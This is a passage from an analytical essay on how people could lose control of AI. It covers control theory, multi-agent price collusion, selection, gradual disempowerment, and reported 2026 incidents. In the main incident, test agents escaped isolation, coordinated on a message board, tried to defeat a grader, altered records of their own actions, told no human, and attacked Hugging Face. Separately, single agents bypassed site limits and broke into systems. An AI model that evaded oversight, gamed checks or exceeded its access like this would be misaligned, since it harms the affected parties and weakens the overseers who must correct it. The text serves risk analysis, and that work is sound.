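Despite the paper's title, the theorem also does not cover every good regulator. A regulator with two identical heaters could choose between them at random and still keep the room at exactly 20°C. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that such regulators exist and call them unnecessarily complex. The researcher John Wentworth, quoted in *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, thinks the title may be the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper.

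Outcomes can have low entropy and still be bad. If opening the windows on mild days brought the room down to 10°C, a regulator could leave the heating off in cold weather and open the windows in mild weather. The room would always be at 10°C, which is a complete success by the theorem's criterion. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

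*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the theorem that does cover every good regulator. Virgo and colleagues call a system a good regulator if, from some starting points, it keeps itself and its surroundings within a desired range indefinitely. An observer can always describe such a system as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating those beliefs from what it senses. But the beliefs may be trivial, which is how Virgo and colleagues explain why many simple artificial creatures can do their tasks with no apparent model. They also regard the beliefs as part of the observer's description, so the theorem does not show that a regulator contains anything an engineer would call a model.

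The internal model principle, from control engineering, is a more demanding result. Roughly, it says that a controller that completely cancels a recurring disturbance must contain a copy of the process that produces the disturbance. For example, a heater would need an hourly cycle to cancel a draught that returns every hour. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) describes the extension to nonlinear systems, in which effects need not be proportional to their causes. This extension assumes that certain equations have smooth solutions and that part of the system is stable. Nobody has shown that an AI agent meets such conditions.

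Chin and colleagues cite a theorem by Conant and Ashby for the claim that a decision-maker needs a good model of what it is trying to influence. The theorem does not establish this, but control does require some knowledge of what one's own interventions will do, though this can be much less than a forecast of everything the system will do. For example, a person who does not know whether turning a dial will make the room warmer or colder cannot use it to control the temperature.

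Conant and Ashby's paper supports premise 4 better where it discusses two kinds of regulation. A regulator can respond to an error after it occurs, or respond to the cause before there is an error. A cow does both to stay warm. If its blood cools, its brain makes its body produce more heat, but its skin normally senses cold air first and starts the response before the blood cools. Conant and Ashby conclude that regulation by error can only partly succeed, because some error has to happen first. That limitation is minor if the error is a slightly chilly room, but serious if the first error is a disaster.

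They also note that if a system's behaviour changes over time, the best regulator's rule has to change with it. This connects premise 4 to premise 3, because a rule for correcting last month's version of a self-improving agent may be wrong for this month's.

### When feedback is enough

People can control an unpredictable system by feedback if four conditions hold:

1. They see errors in time.
2. They can survive the errors that happen before correction.
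3. Correction works faster than the harm grows.
4. The system does not work against whoever is correcting it.

Suppose an agent starts corrupting a company's customer records, beginning with one, and the number of damaged records doubles every ten minutes. Staff check the records every hour, need another half hour to stop the agent, and can repair up to 10,000 records. In the worst case, they stop the agent after 90 minutes, when it has damaged 512 records, and they can repair them all. They don't need to know in advance which records the agent will damage, or why. But if the agent works four times as fast, the damage passes 10,000 records after about 33 minutes, possibly before staff have checked.

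The company therefore still has to predict how fast the harm could grow and how much of it the company could repair. This is much easier than predicting what the agent will do, but people can get it wrong, especially if the agent's speed changes with each new version.

More capable AI makes all four conditions harder to meet. Speed is the clearest example. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), one way people could lose control is that groups of agents interact too fast for anyone to step in. Automatic safeguards can be just as fast, as the pause in the Flash Crash was, but someone has to decide in advance what will trigger them. To do so, they need to anticipate the kind of failure, but not when or why it will happen.

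Errors become harder to catch in time as people give AI systems work whose results take longer to judge. If an agent writes a faulty program, a test may reveal the fault in minutes. If it recommends a strategy to a company's board, the board may not find out for years whether the advice was bad. Chin and colleagues note that such high-level decisions are hard to prove wrong, both at the time and for long afterwards. Because the board cannot rely on feedback, it needs either a forecast or a way to try the advice on a small scale first.

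Whether people can survive an AI system's error depends largely on what they have connected the system to. Bengio and colleagues identify three factors: how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can reach, and what it has permission to do. An airline's chatbot once promised a passenger a discount that the company did not offer. The mistake cost little, and it would have cost no more if the chatbot had been more capable. But companies have reason to give better systems more access, and competition may push them to do so before they have adequate safeguards.

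Dependence on a few suppliers also makes errors harder to recover from. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through APIs in 2025, according to a figure that Chin and colleagues cite. One faulty update could therefore affect a large share of companies on the same day, including those that would normally help the others recover.

The fourth condition differs from the others because an AI system, unlike the weather a thermostat compensates for, may try to defeat the control. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which models, told to achieve a goal "at all costs", disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. In February 2026 they judged that AI systems could not yet cause loss of control in their sense, partly because agents could not work on their own for long enough. That reason has dated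 quickly. They reported that agents could reliably do some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, and METR has since estimated the task length for Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The two figures may assume different success rates, but the difference is large.

If a system resists correction, the other three conditions may fail too. The system can hide its errors so that people see them too late, and the harm can continue while they believe they have stopped it. In the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation, feedback began properly when the maintainers objected, but the agent responded by hiding what it had done.

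Premise 4 is therefore most plausible for systems that might resist correction. To rely on feedback, people need to predict that such a system will accept correction, even if they can predict little else about it. A low rate of resistance in tests is only limited evidence of this, because models can often recognise a test. Alternatively, developers can restrict what the system can do so that its resistance would not matter, as with a chess program that can only play moves. They give up some of this protection each time they let an agent run code, spend money or direct other agents.

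## How control can be lost when no single system takes it

Suppose 100 farms take water from one pipeline, and each farm has an AI agent that runs its irrigation. Each farmer tells the agent never to draw more than 12 cubic metres an hour. The pipeline can supply 1,000 cubic metres an hour, and above that the pressure drops and nobody gets water. On a hot afternoon, all 100 agents draw the 12 cubic metres an hour that their owners allow, so the total reaches 1,200 and the pipeline fails.

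No farmer can prevent this alone. If one farmer halves their limit, the total falls only to 1,194, and at least 34 farmers would have to halve theirs to keep the water flowing. The water company could prevent it by capping every farm at 10. Until someone prevents it, the farmers have lost control of their water supply, although each still controls their own agent. This is aggregate loss of control, in which each system does roughly what its owner asks but people cannot steer what the systems do together.

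The farmers lose control because nobody is using any power over the total. Nothing in the example is hard to predict, since anyone who knew the limits could have multiplied 12 by 100. The loss of control therefore does not depend on premise 4, that people cannot control what they cannot predict.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of agents by the agents' goals and whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents that share a goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals reach a result that could have been better for some of them without making the others worse off. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, for example as sellers in a market.

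Researchers tested miscoordination with two language models that planned how to drive. They trained one on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Each model would have passed a test of its own country's rule, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

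Hammond and colleagues illustrate conflict with an experiment in which groups of agents shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The researchers tried 15 language models, and even with the most advanced ones the resource survived only 54% of the time. When one agent began to take too much, others often took more too. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better. But Hammond and colleagues expect greater capability to help mainly with miscoordination, because agents that communicate well can agree on a plan. They think it could make conflict and collusion worse, because in those cases the agents' own goals are at odds with the result people want.

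Hammond and colleagues also describe seven factors that make such failures more likely, including the network through which agents pass information. In one of their experiments, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. At first it correctly answered about 96% of factual questions from the text, but by the eighth rewrite it answered fewer than 60% correctly. The average loss was about 6% per rewrite, which an editor might accept after checking only one rewrite.

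Networks can also leave people little time to act. In one simulation, a single doctored image spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubles at each step, it passes a million after 20 steps.

### When the agents are copies

Now suppose that each irrigation agent draws 12 cubic metres in half of all hours and 4 in the other half. The average total is 800, well within what the pipeline can supply. If the agents choose their hours independently, the pipeline fails only when more than 75 of them draw the larger amount at once. The chance of this in any hour is less than one in ten million. But if the agents are copies of one model reading the same weather forecast, they may all choose the same hours. In that case the pipeline fails half the time,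 even though the average total is still 800.

Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a few similar models, because only wealthy companies can afford to build the best ones. Agents built on the same model share its biases, faults and security weaknesses. Models from different companies may also fail in the same ways, because their training data overlap and some are trained on text written by other models. As a partial remedy, they suggest using a mix of models, releasing updates gradually and watching for agents that act in unison.

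Using a mix of models has its own problems, as the driving experiment shows. Similarity can also help agents cooperate. An agent that knows it is dealing with a copy of itself may expect the copy to make the same choice, and so choose the action that is best if both take it. This reasoning would save the farmers' water supply, but it might also lead two shops' agents to raise their prices.

### High prices that nobody ordered

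Pricing is the best-studied case of aggregate harm from software that does what its owners want. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had pairs of simple learning programs compete as sellers in a simulated market. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered both sellers' last prices, so there were 225 possible situations. For each price in each situation, it kept an estimate of how much profit would follow. After each round it updated one estimate:

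new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next round).

The number α sets how fast each program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives future profit. The programs began by trying prices at random and gradually settled on those that had worked best. They had no instructions to cooperate and could communicate only through their prices.

To measure the result, Calvano and colleagues calculated how much of the extra profit from a perfect cartel the programs obtained:

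profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit).

The gain is 0% under ordinary competition and 100% under a perfect cartel. The average gain ranged from 70% to 90% across the learning settings tested.

The programs kept prices high by retaliating. If one cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and then both gradually returned to the high price. Calvano and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the programs' memory, which made retaliation impossible, and the profit gain became small. When they instead gave future profit much less weight in the programs' calculations, the gain fell from over 80% to 16%.

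In this market, the sellers' profits were much easier to predict than their prices, so a regulator could have forecast the harm to customers without knowing what either seller would charge next. With the most closely studied settings, the two sellers ended up charging the same constant price in just over a quarter of 1,000 sessions. In more than a third, prices kept moving in cycles. Yet the average profit gain was 85%, with a standard deviation of only 11 percentage points.

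Language models largely remove the objection that pricing programs learn too slowly to matter. With typical settings, the earlier programs took about 850,000 rounds to settle, which is more than 2,300 years at one price a day, although prices began to rise much earlier. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave pairs of GPT-4 agents only 300 rounds and told them to maximise long-run profit. The agents still reached prices well above the competitive level, even though they did not know that their competitor was a computer program and nothing in their instructions suggested avoiding a price war.

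Small differences in the wording of the instructions had large effects. One version repeated that the agent should protect profits, while another mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to high prices, but the first led to higher ones and to profits close to a cartel's. To find out why, Fish and colleagues reset some runs to an earlier round and replaced the agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged substantially more. In the August 2026 version of the paper, they report that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

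It is less clear how far these results apply to real markets, because real sellers differ from one another. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers, using agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two alike, both planning for the long run | 22% |
| One planning for the long run, one short-sighted | 10% |
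| One with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model | 21% |
| Three alike | 36% |
| Four alike | 11% |
| Five alike | 3% |

Most differences between the sellers weakened the effect, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model tended to set the high price and the smaller one followed. Prices were higher with three sellers than with two, although they took longer to settle. Adding more sellers lowered prices only after the third.

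Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a more competitive market, in which every customer buys from the cheapest seller. Theory predicts prices close to cost in such a market, and most older learning programs reached that level. Language-model agents kept prices high if they set a new price each round after reading the full price history, including their rival's prices. But agents that read a summary of their own profits and chose a mix of prices for many rounds at once moved towards the competitive price. An authority that inspected only the model and its instructions could therefore miss what determines the prices customers pay, namely what information the agents receive and how they set prices.

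There is also evidence from real petrol stations in Germany, many of which adopted pricing algorithms from 2017, before today's language models existed. A study cited by Hammond and colleagues found that adoption raised profit margins by 28% in places with two competing stations. According to Keppo and colleagues, the same research found that margins rose only when all local competitors had adopted the software.

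The sellers in these markets have not lost control, since their agents earn the profits they asked for, but customers have lost the protection that competition normally gives them. Whether a government has also lost control depends on what the law lets it do. Calvano and colleagues point out that competition policy typically targets explicit agreements, which these programs never make. A government could change that policy, or restrict the data that sellers share, as the US Justice Department has tried to do in its case against the property software company RealPage. This loss of control can therefore be reversed, though that depends more on new rules than on better forecasts.

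### A process that carries on without any one agent

Some writers think that much larger losses of control could arise in a similar way. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, described one in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes* (2021). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies that hand their management to AI systems outcompete those that do not.
2. These companies come to trade mostly with one another, and depend less and less on human workers and customers.
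3. If one company holds back, others take over its business, so stopping any one of them changes little.
4. Together the companies use up things that people need to live but machines do not, such as drinking water and farmland.

Critch calls such a process "agent-agnostic" because it continues no matter which agents carry it out. The farmers' pipeline works the same way on a small scale, since it fails no matter which farmer cuts back. In Critch's scenario, though, humanity permanently loses control of the economy and then dies out, without any AI system ever seizing power.

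In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the first step. They argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. For example, Uber and Cruise gave up their robotaxi programmes after serious accidents, while the more cautious Waymo expanded. Their argument is a good reason to expect companies to control AI whose mistakes cost them money. It applies less well to the last step, because a company that drains a shared river may suffer very little of the harm.

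The second step seems the weakest. Companies that traded only with one another would still have human shareholders who could demand their profits, and governments that tax them and could limit their use of water. Critch's scenario requires these owners and governments to stop using their power, or to find that it no longer works. The story gives some reasons why this might happen, such as decisions becoming too fast and complicated for a board to follow, but these reasons need to be argued for separately.

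### Selection among AI systems

In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) ask what happens to well-behaved agents that compete with badly behaved ones. They imagine 100 fishing boats that hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety boats turn back and earn nothing, while ten carry on and return with a full catch. More captains may ignore the next warning.

Bariach and Law use "unruly swarms" to mean populations of agents whose behaviour nobody could predict from the work of making each agent safe. But most readers can guess what the captains of the boats will learn, so the example is more convincing as a case about incentives. Bariach and Law recommend investing as much in the rules and incentives that agents work under as in the agents themselves, because some agents in any open environment will behave badly, whether by accident or by design.

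Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, made a more general argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that AI systems meet the conditions for evolution by natural selection. They vary because developers build many different ones, new versions inherit traits from old ones, and some versions spread more widely because more people copy or buy them. He also argues that competition between companies and between armies will favour systems that replace people, deceive them and gain power. After enough generations, such systems would dominate and people would lose control to them.

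Selection can change a population quickly even if no agent changes or wants power. Suppose 10% of agents break a rule that the others obey, and this makes the ratio of rule-breakers to other agents grow by 20% each round. The rule-breakers make up about half of all agents after 12 rounds and about 90% after 24.

The evidence on whether selection makes language models less cooperative is mixed. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, agents played a game that rewarded selfishness, and each new generation could inherit the strategies of the most successful players. Cooperation stayed at around 80% to 90% among Claude agents. It started at about 70% among GPT-4 agents and declined, and was often below 60% among Gemini agents. An agent's starting character can therefore withstand some selection. But each population contained only one company's model, so the experiment does not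 show how Claude agents would fare among less cooperative ones, the situation the 90 boats were in.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich dispute Hendrycks's premise about which traits selection will favor. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), they compare the development of AI to the breeding of farm animals, which also meets the minimal conditions for natural selection. Breeders chose docile animals, and customers may likewise choose obedient AI systems. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision would be very dangerous, so the disagreement is partly about how much of the selection people will continue to do. Customers can also judge an assistant only by what they can see, and may buy the one that seems most honest instead of the one that is most honest.

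People can also counteract selection without predicting what individual agents will do. In the example above, the ratio of rule-breakers to other agents grows by a factor of 1.2 each round. If inspectors find and remove one in six rule-breakers each round, the ratio stops growing, since 1.2 × 5/6 = 1. If they remove more, rule-breaking becomes rarer. The inspectors need to recognise violations and keep up with the agents.

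### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies without AI systems seeking power or improving suddenly. The main steps of the argument are:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, partly because they depend on people's work, spending and taxes.
2. AI systems become better or cheaper than people in most of these roles, and competition pushes companies and governments to use them.
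3. As institutions depend less on people, people have less influence over them.
4. A loss of influence in one area weakens people in the others, for example when companies use profits from AI to shape laws and public opinion.
5. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may be unable to meet even their basic needs.

For the first step, they point out that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and that the share of output paid to workers had stayed near 60% for over a century. For the third, they give the example of states that live on oil revenue, which don't need their citizens' taxes and can become less responsive to what their citizens want. Autocracies still need people to serve as soldiers and police, and those people may refuse an order. A state with automated security forces would not need them.

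The process could be pleasant for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues describe a stage of "relative disempowerment", in which people may get richer and enjoy better public services while having less and less say over where resources go. This could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions. They conclude that making individual systems do what their designers intend would not be enough to prevent disempowerment, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

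Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario leaves out most of what societies do when technology threatens them. In his view, the many feedback loops that Kulveit and colleagues describe all make the problem worse. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight back, so AI's spread could stall, reverse or take different courses in different countries. He does not predict that this will go smoothly, and thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could itself cause social upheaval, perhaps before the technology arrives.

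Kulveit and colleagues argue that resistance may fail because people would have to resist with the influence they are losing. In an invented example, automation takes away 5 percentage points of people's influence each year, and resistance restores a tenth of whatever influence they still have. At 80%, resistance restores 8 points, more than automation takes, so people recover. At 40%, it restores only 4 points, and their influence keeps shrinking. Under these assumptions, resistance succeeds only if it starts while people still have more than 50% of their influence.

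Jedlička is therefore most persuasive about the early stages, when strikes still hurt employers and voters can still remove governments. People have often resisted new technology successfully, but in every case the institutions still needed people. The main dispute is about what happens when institutions no longer need them, and no past case settles it.

Narayanan and Kapoor challenge the second step. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, and think that as it spreads, a growing share of human work will be directing and checking AI systems. If so, companies and governments would still depend on people. But slow change alone does not rule out gradual disempowerment. It would give people more time to respond, and could also make the loss of control harder to notice.

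### Steering a sum that nobody can predict

Regulators already influence markets without predicting what each participant will do. A central bank changes interest rates, watches inflation and adjusts again, though it does not know what any household will buy next month. A fisheries authority can set a total catch and close the season once boats have landed that amount, without knowing how much each boat will catch. Both rely on feedback, and the fishing quota would solve much of the fishing-boat problem that Bariach and Law describe.

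Regulators with such powers can still fail. Canada limited the catch of northern cod, but based the limits on estimates of the stock that were too high. It closed the fishery in 1992, after the cod had collapsed. An authority that oversees AI agents would also have to know what to measure. Prices are easy to see, but Kulveit and colleagues say that people lack good measures of their own influence. They propose tracking, for example, the share of major company decisions that AI systems make.

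The authority must also be independent of what it regulates. Kulveit and colleagues note that tobacco companies spent decades influencing governments and public opinion, and companies that profit from AI may do the same with better tools. This is the hardest part of their argument to answer, because a state that no longer depended on its citizens would have less reason to regulate on their behalf.

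Agents from different companies and countries may have no common authority. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few large platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. He prefers dividing power among several institutions, as markets do, to having a single ruler. His practical test is whether someone harmed by the combined behaviour of many agents can reach anyone with the authority to put it right. The farmers could call the water company, but a customer who pays too much because of two sellers' pricing agents may have nobody to call.

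### Which routes need unpredictability or self-improvement

The table compares these routes to a loss of control with the argument from unpredictability.

| Route | Needs unpredictability? | Needs self-improvement? |
|---|---|---|
| Overuse of a shared resource | No | No |
| High prices without an agreement | No | No, though the sellers adapt to each other |
| Copies of one model failing together | Usually, because people would fix a fault they foresaw | No |
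| Critch's automated companies | No | No, but AI systems must be able to run companies |
| Hendrycks's selection | No | No, because people can build and choose the new versions |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | No, gradual progress by human researchers is enough |

Refuting premises 1 to 4 would therefore leave most of these routes open.

Self-improvement matters mainly because it could leave people less time to respond. In the selection example, rule-breaking agents take 12 years to grow from a tenth of all agents to half if they spread only when companies release new models once a year, but 12 weeks if agents copy successful instructions from one another every week. With weekly copying, an authority that inspected the agents once a year would find nearly all of them breaking the rule.

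## Agent groups in practice: the July 2026 attack and teams that stayed on task

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a security test on tens of thousands of AI agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In its technical report, OpenAI calls this the first known case of an unauthorised attack by a group of AI agents.

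The other main account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI chose the period they could study, June 26 to July 13, and could redact what they wrote. The investigators could not run the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

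Reading the transcripts by hand would have taken too long, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. METR could not rule out that the analysis agents had misled the investigators. The account also changed as more data arrived, because the transcripts available on the first two visits covered only about 30% of the attack-related messages.

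### How isolated agents became a group

The test was a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent software with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Some tasks are unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet these made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the agents' message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

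The board began on the evening of July 8 with an agent that had concluded its task was impossible. It had noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages, and it left a request for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task, and they could have submitted it for full marks. But the paper describing ExploitGym had led them to believe that an automated grader would fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past this check, which OpenAI did not run.

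About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder handed over its notes, and the newcomer divided the work into projects. While it was active, the newcomer sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Agents that took on its assignments often passed parts of them to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to the newcomer. The sample is small, so the true share could be from about 17% to 48%.

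Some of the work could ruin an agent's chances on its own task. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to run risky experiments to benefit the others. One agent promised to take part and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that the result would save hundreds of others, and the first agent appears to have given in.

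### Why nearly all of them joined the attack

The attack on Hugging Face started as a side project. Agents hoped to find records there of other test runs, which might show how the grader worked. Early on July 11, one agent got a Hugging Face server to reveal internal data. A second agent reproduced the result and posted it, and hundreds stopped what they were doing to join in. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part, though some only briefly.

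The investigators had an AI system label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the grader or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
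| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR did not check these labels in detail. If they are roughly right, most agents joined without another agent assigning them the job. The coordinator was not one of the attack's main organisers. The agents already shared a problem, and they all learned of a possible solution from the board at the same time.

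The two reports give different motives for the attack. OpenAI describes agents trying to steal solutions, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to understand the grader. Keeping solutions out of reach would help if the agents wanted to steal them, but if they wanted to understand the grader, telling them how it worked might have prevented the attack. They might then have submitted the flags they had calculated, though.

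Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR describes only one agent that refused entirely, after judging that another agent's uploads were malicious. A few held back in part. One would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using stolen credentials. Another asked the others on the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, and complied when one of them vetoed this as manipulation of a real person. Agents on the board therefore sometimes restrained each other as well as encouraging each other.

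No agent told a human, and the investigators found only three to six agents in the full set of transcripts that considered doing so. Some of these decided that reporting was not their task, some saw no way to do it, and some told the board instead.

OpenAI's training probably contributed. About 95% of the agents ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Some of this training happened while earlier agents were already using an improvised message board. OpenAI says that training reinforced this behaviour and that serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one training run. The behaviour of earlier agents therefore helped shape the model that later agents ran on.

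### Whether anyone could have predicted it

OpenAI had most of the information it needed to predict the attack in outline. In May, an agent in training left a note asking other agents for a file it lacked, and such notes grew into the first message board. By the end of that month, agents had reached the internet and used passwords they found there to write to Hugging Face. An internal team noticed some of this. On June 27, an alarm led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board, but the people on call advised that the run did not have to stop. A week later, the agents' traffic brought down the package store. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on July 7, but agents were back on the internet early the next day.

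Anyone who had all these facts could have forecast that agents with impossible tasks would communicate again and look for a way out, and might even have guessed the target. But the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not know how significant the board was. At least part of the failure was therefore in passing on information, which premise 1 does not cover. Warnings are also easier to pick out afterwards, and neither report gives the number of similar alarms that turned out to be false.

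The details were much harder to foresee. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, knew the attack had happened when she began work, but has written that her picture of it was fundamentally wrong. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, that reports of agents leaving each other notes were probably garbled, and that the agents were trying to get the answers. She did not expect agents to risk their own tasks for one another or to tamper with the records of their own actions. METR found such tampering, on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts. An expert who knew the outcome could not work out the steps that led to it, though her surprise also partly reflects how little OpenAI had published by then.

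Some of the details look accidental. On July 9 an agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, and nobody wrote to it. Another agent did the same about five hours later, and this time the practice spread.

Researchers might have been able to forecast how often an agent looks for a way out by testing single agents. OpenAI reports, for example, that agents were more likely to use the board when they were allowed more reasoning. Most agents never found the board. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000, the 1,200 that used it were at most 6% of the total. But over 90% of those already on the board when the attack began joined in. To predict that share, researchers would have needed the agents' response function, which they could have measured by showing one agent a series of simulated boards, with more participants in the attack each time, and counting how often it joined. Neither report describes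 such a test before July, and METR could not run one afterwards without the main model.

### What control was lost, and how it ended

Two companies lost control of different things for different lengths of time.

| Who | Lost control of | When | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Parts of its production systems | July 11 to 13 | It cut off the agents' access |
| OpenAI | What its agents did on the internet | July 8 to 20 | It stopped the test and cut the agents' network access |
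| OpenAI | Parts of its own research systems | June 26 to July 5, and again from July 9 | It removed the agents' accounts and began a rebuild on July 20 |

At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR does not know why but suspects that an outside process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI did not stop the attack, and learned that its agents might be responsible only on July 20, after an alert about a separate attack on its own systems.

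Once OpenAI's staff acted, they regained control within days, although they did not find and shut down one last version of the model until July 29. OpenAI had temporarily lost control of some of its agents. The incident was too mild to meet the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control, but it meets the European one because OpenAI could not reliably direct the agents during the attack. Control by feedback requires seeing errors in time, and this was the first of its conditions to fail.

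OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company designed that monitoring knowing what had happened, so this test favors it. Staff did receive an alert on June 27 but let the run continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, and this change in procedure may matter more than the new monitoring.

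OpenAI also found, in preliminary tests, that models were over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when they had the instructions and software that customers' agents use. That is a large improvement for a single agent, but it may be less reassuring for a group. One agent was enough to start this message board, and if the use of message boards fell by the same factor, 12 agents would have used it instead of 1,200.

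### What the group could do that one agent could not

METR concludes that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run. For example, an agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it never sees how the grader handles it. Agents on the board arranged for information about the grading to reach the others after their own runs had ended. A lone agent would have had nobody to send this information to. Most of these attempts failed, but after about two days one revealed the beginning of the command that ran the grader.

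On July 19, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's package store. Shutting down the earlier agents would not have prevented this, because their material would have remained.

It is less clear that the break-in at Hugging Face needed a group. One agent found both the credentials and the first weakness, and another was the first to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. A single agent with enough time might have done it all. Sharing probably made it faster, because many agents could try each step at once. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on one machine to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Measuring the group's contribution would require giving one agent the same total amount of computation, and nobody has reported doing so.

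The agents also hindered each other. They developed rules for assigning owners to projects and vetoing one another's plans, but one agent announced a risky step and gave the others only about 40 seconds to object. In the period METR studied, they did not find a general way past the grader, which was their main aim. METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped them and how much distracted them.

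### Unintended acts by single agents

Most of the incidents that Anthropic reported in the autumn of 2026 involved agents acting individually. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of action, all of which an agent can take without help. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on its tool for fetching web pages. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a homicide tip that began "I may have information regarding this case", according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

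Anthropic says these acts had minimal impact and were much less serious than incidents it had reported earlier. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, which did not depend on predicting which website Claude would misuse next.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers the earlier incidents. In four cases, Claude broke into real systems during tests that had accidentally left it connected to the internet. Each case involved a single copy of Claude, which Anthropic says never tried to coordinate with other agents. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a January break-in that the company discovered only in August. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

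Individual behaviour is easier to express as a rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs (21%) of the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation. If the runs were independent, the true rate is probably between 11% and 35%. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face do not give a comparable rate, because they were reading the same message board and reacting to one another. For predicting what another group would do, they are closer to one observation than to 700. There may be more such groups to observe, since METR notes that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards.

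### Teams that wrote proofs

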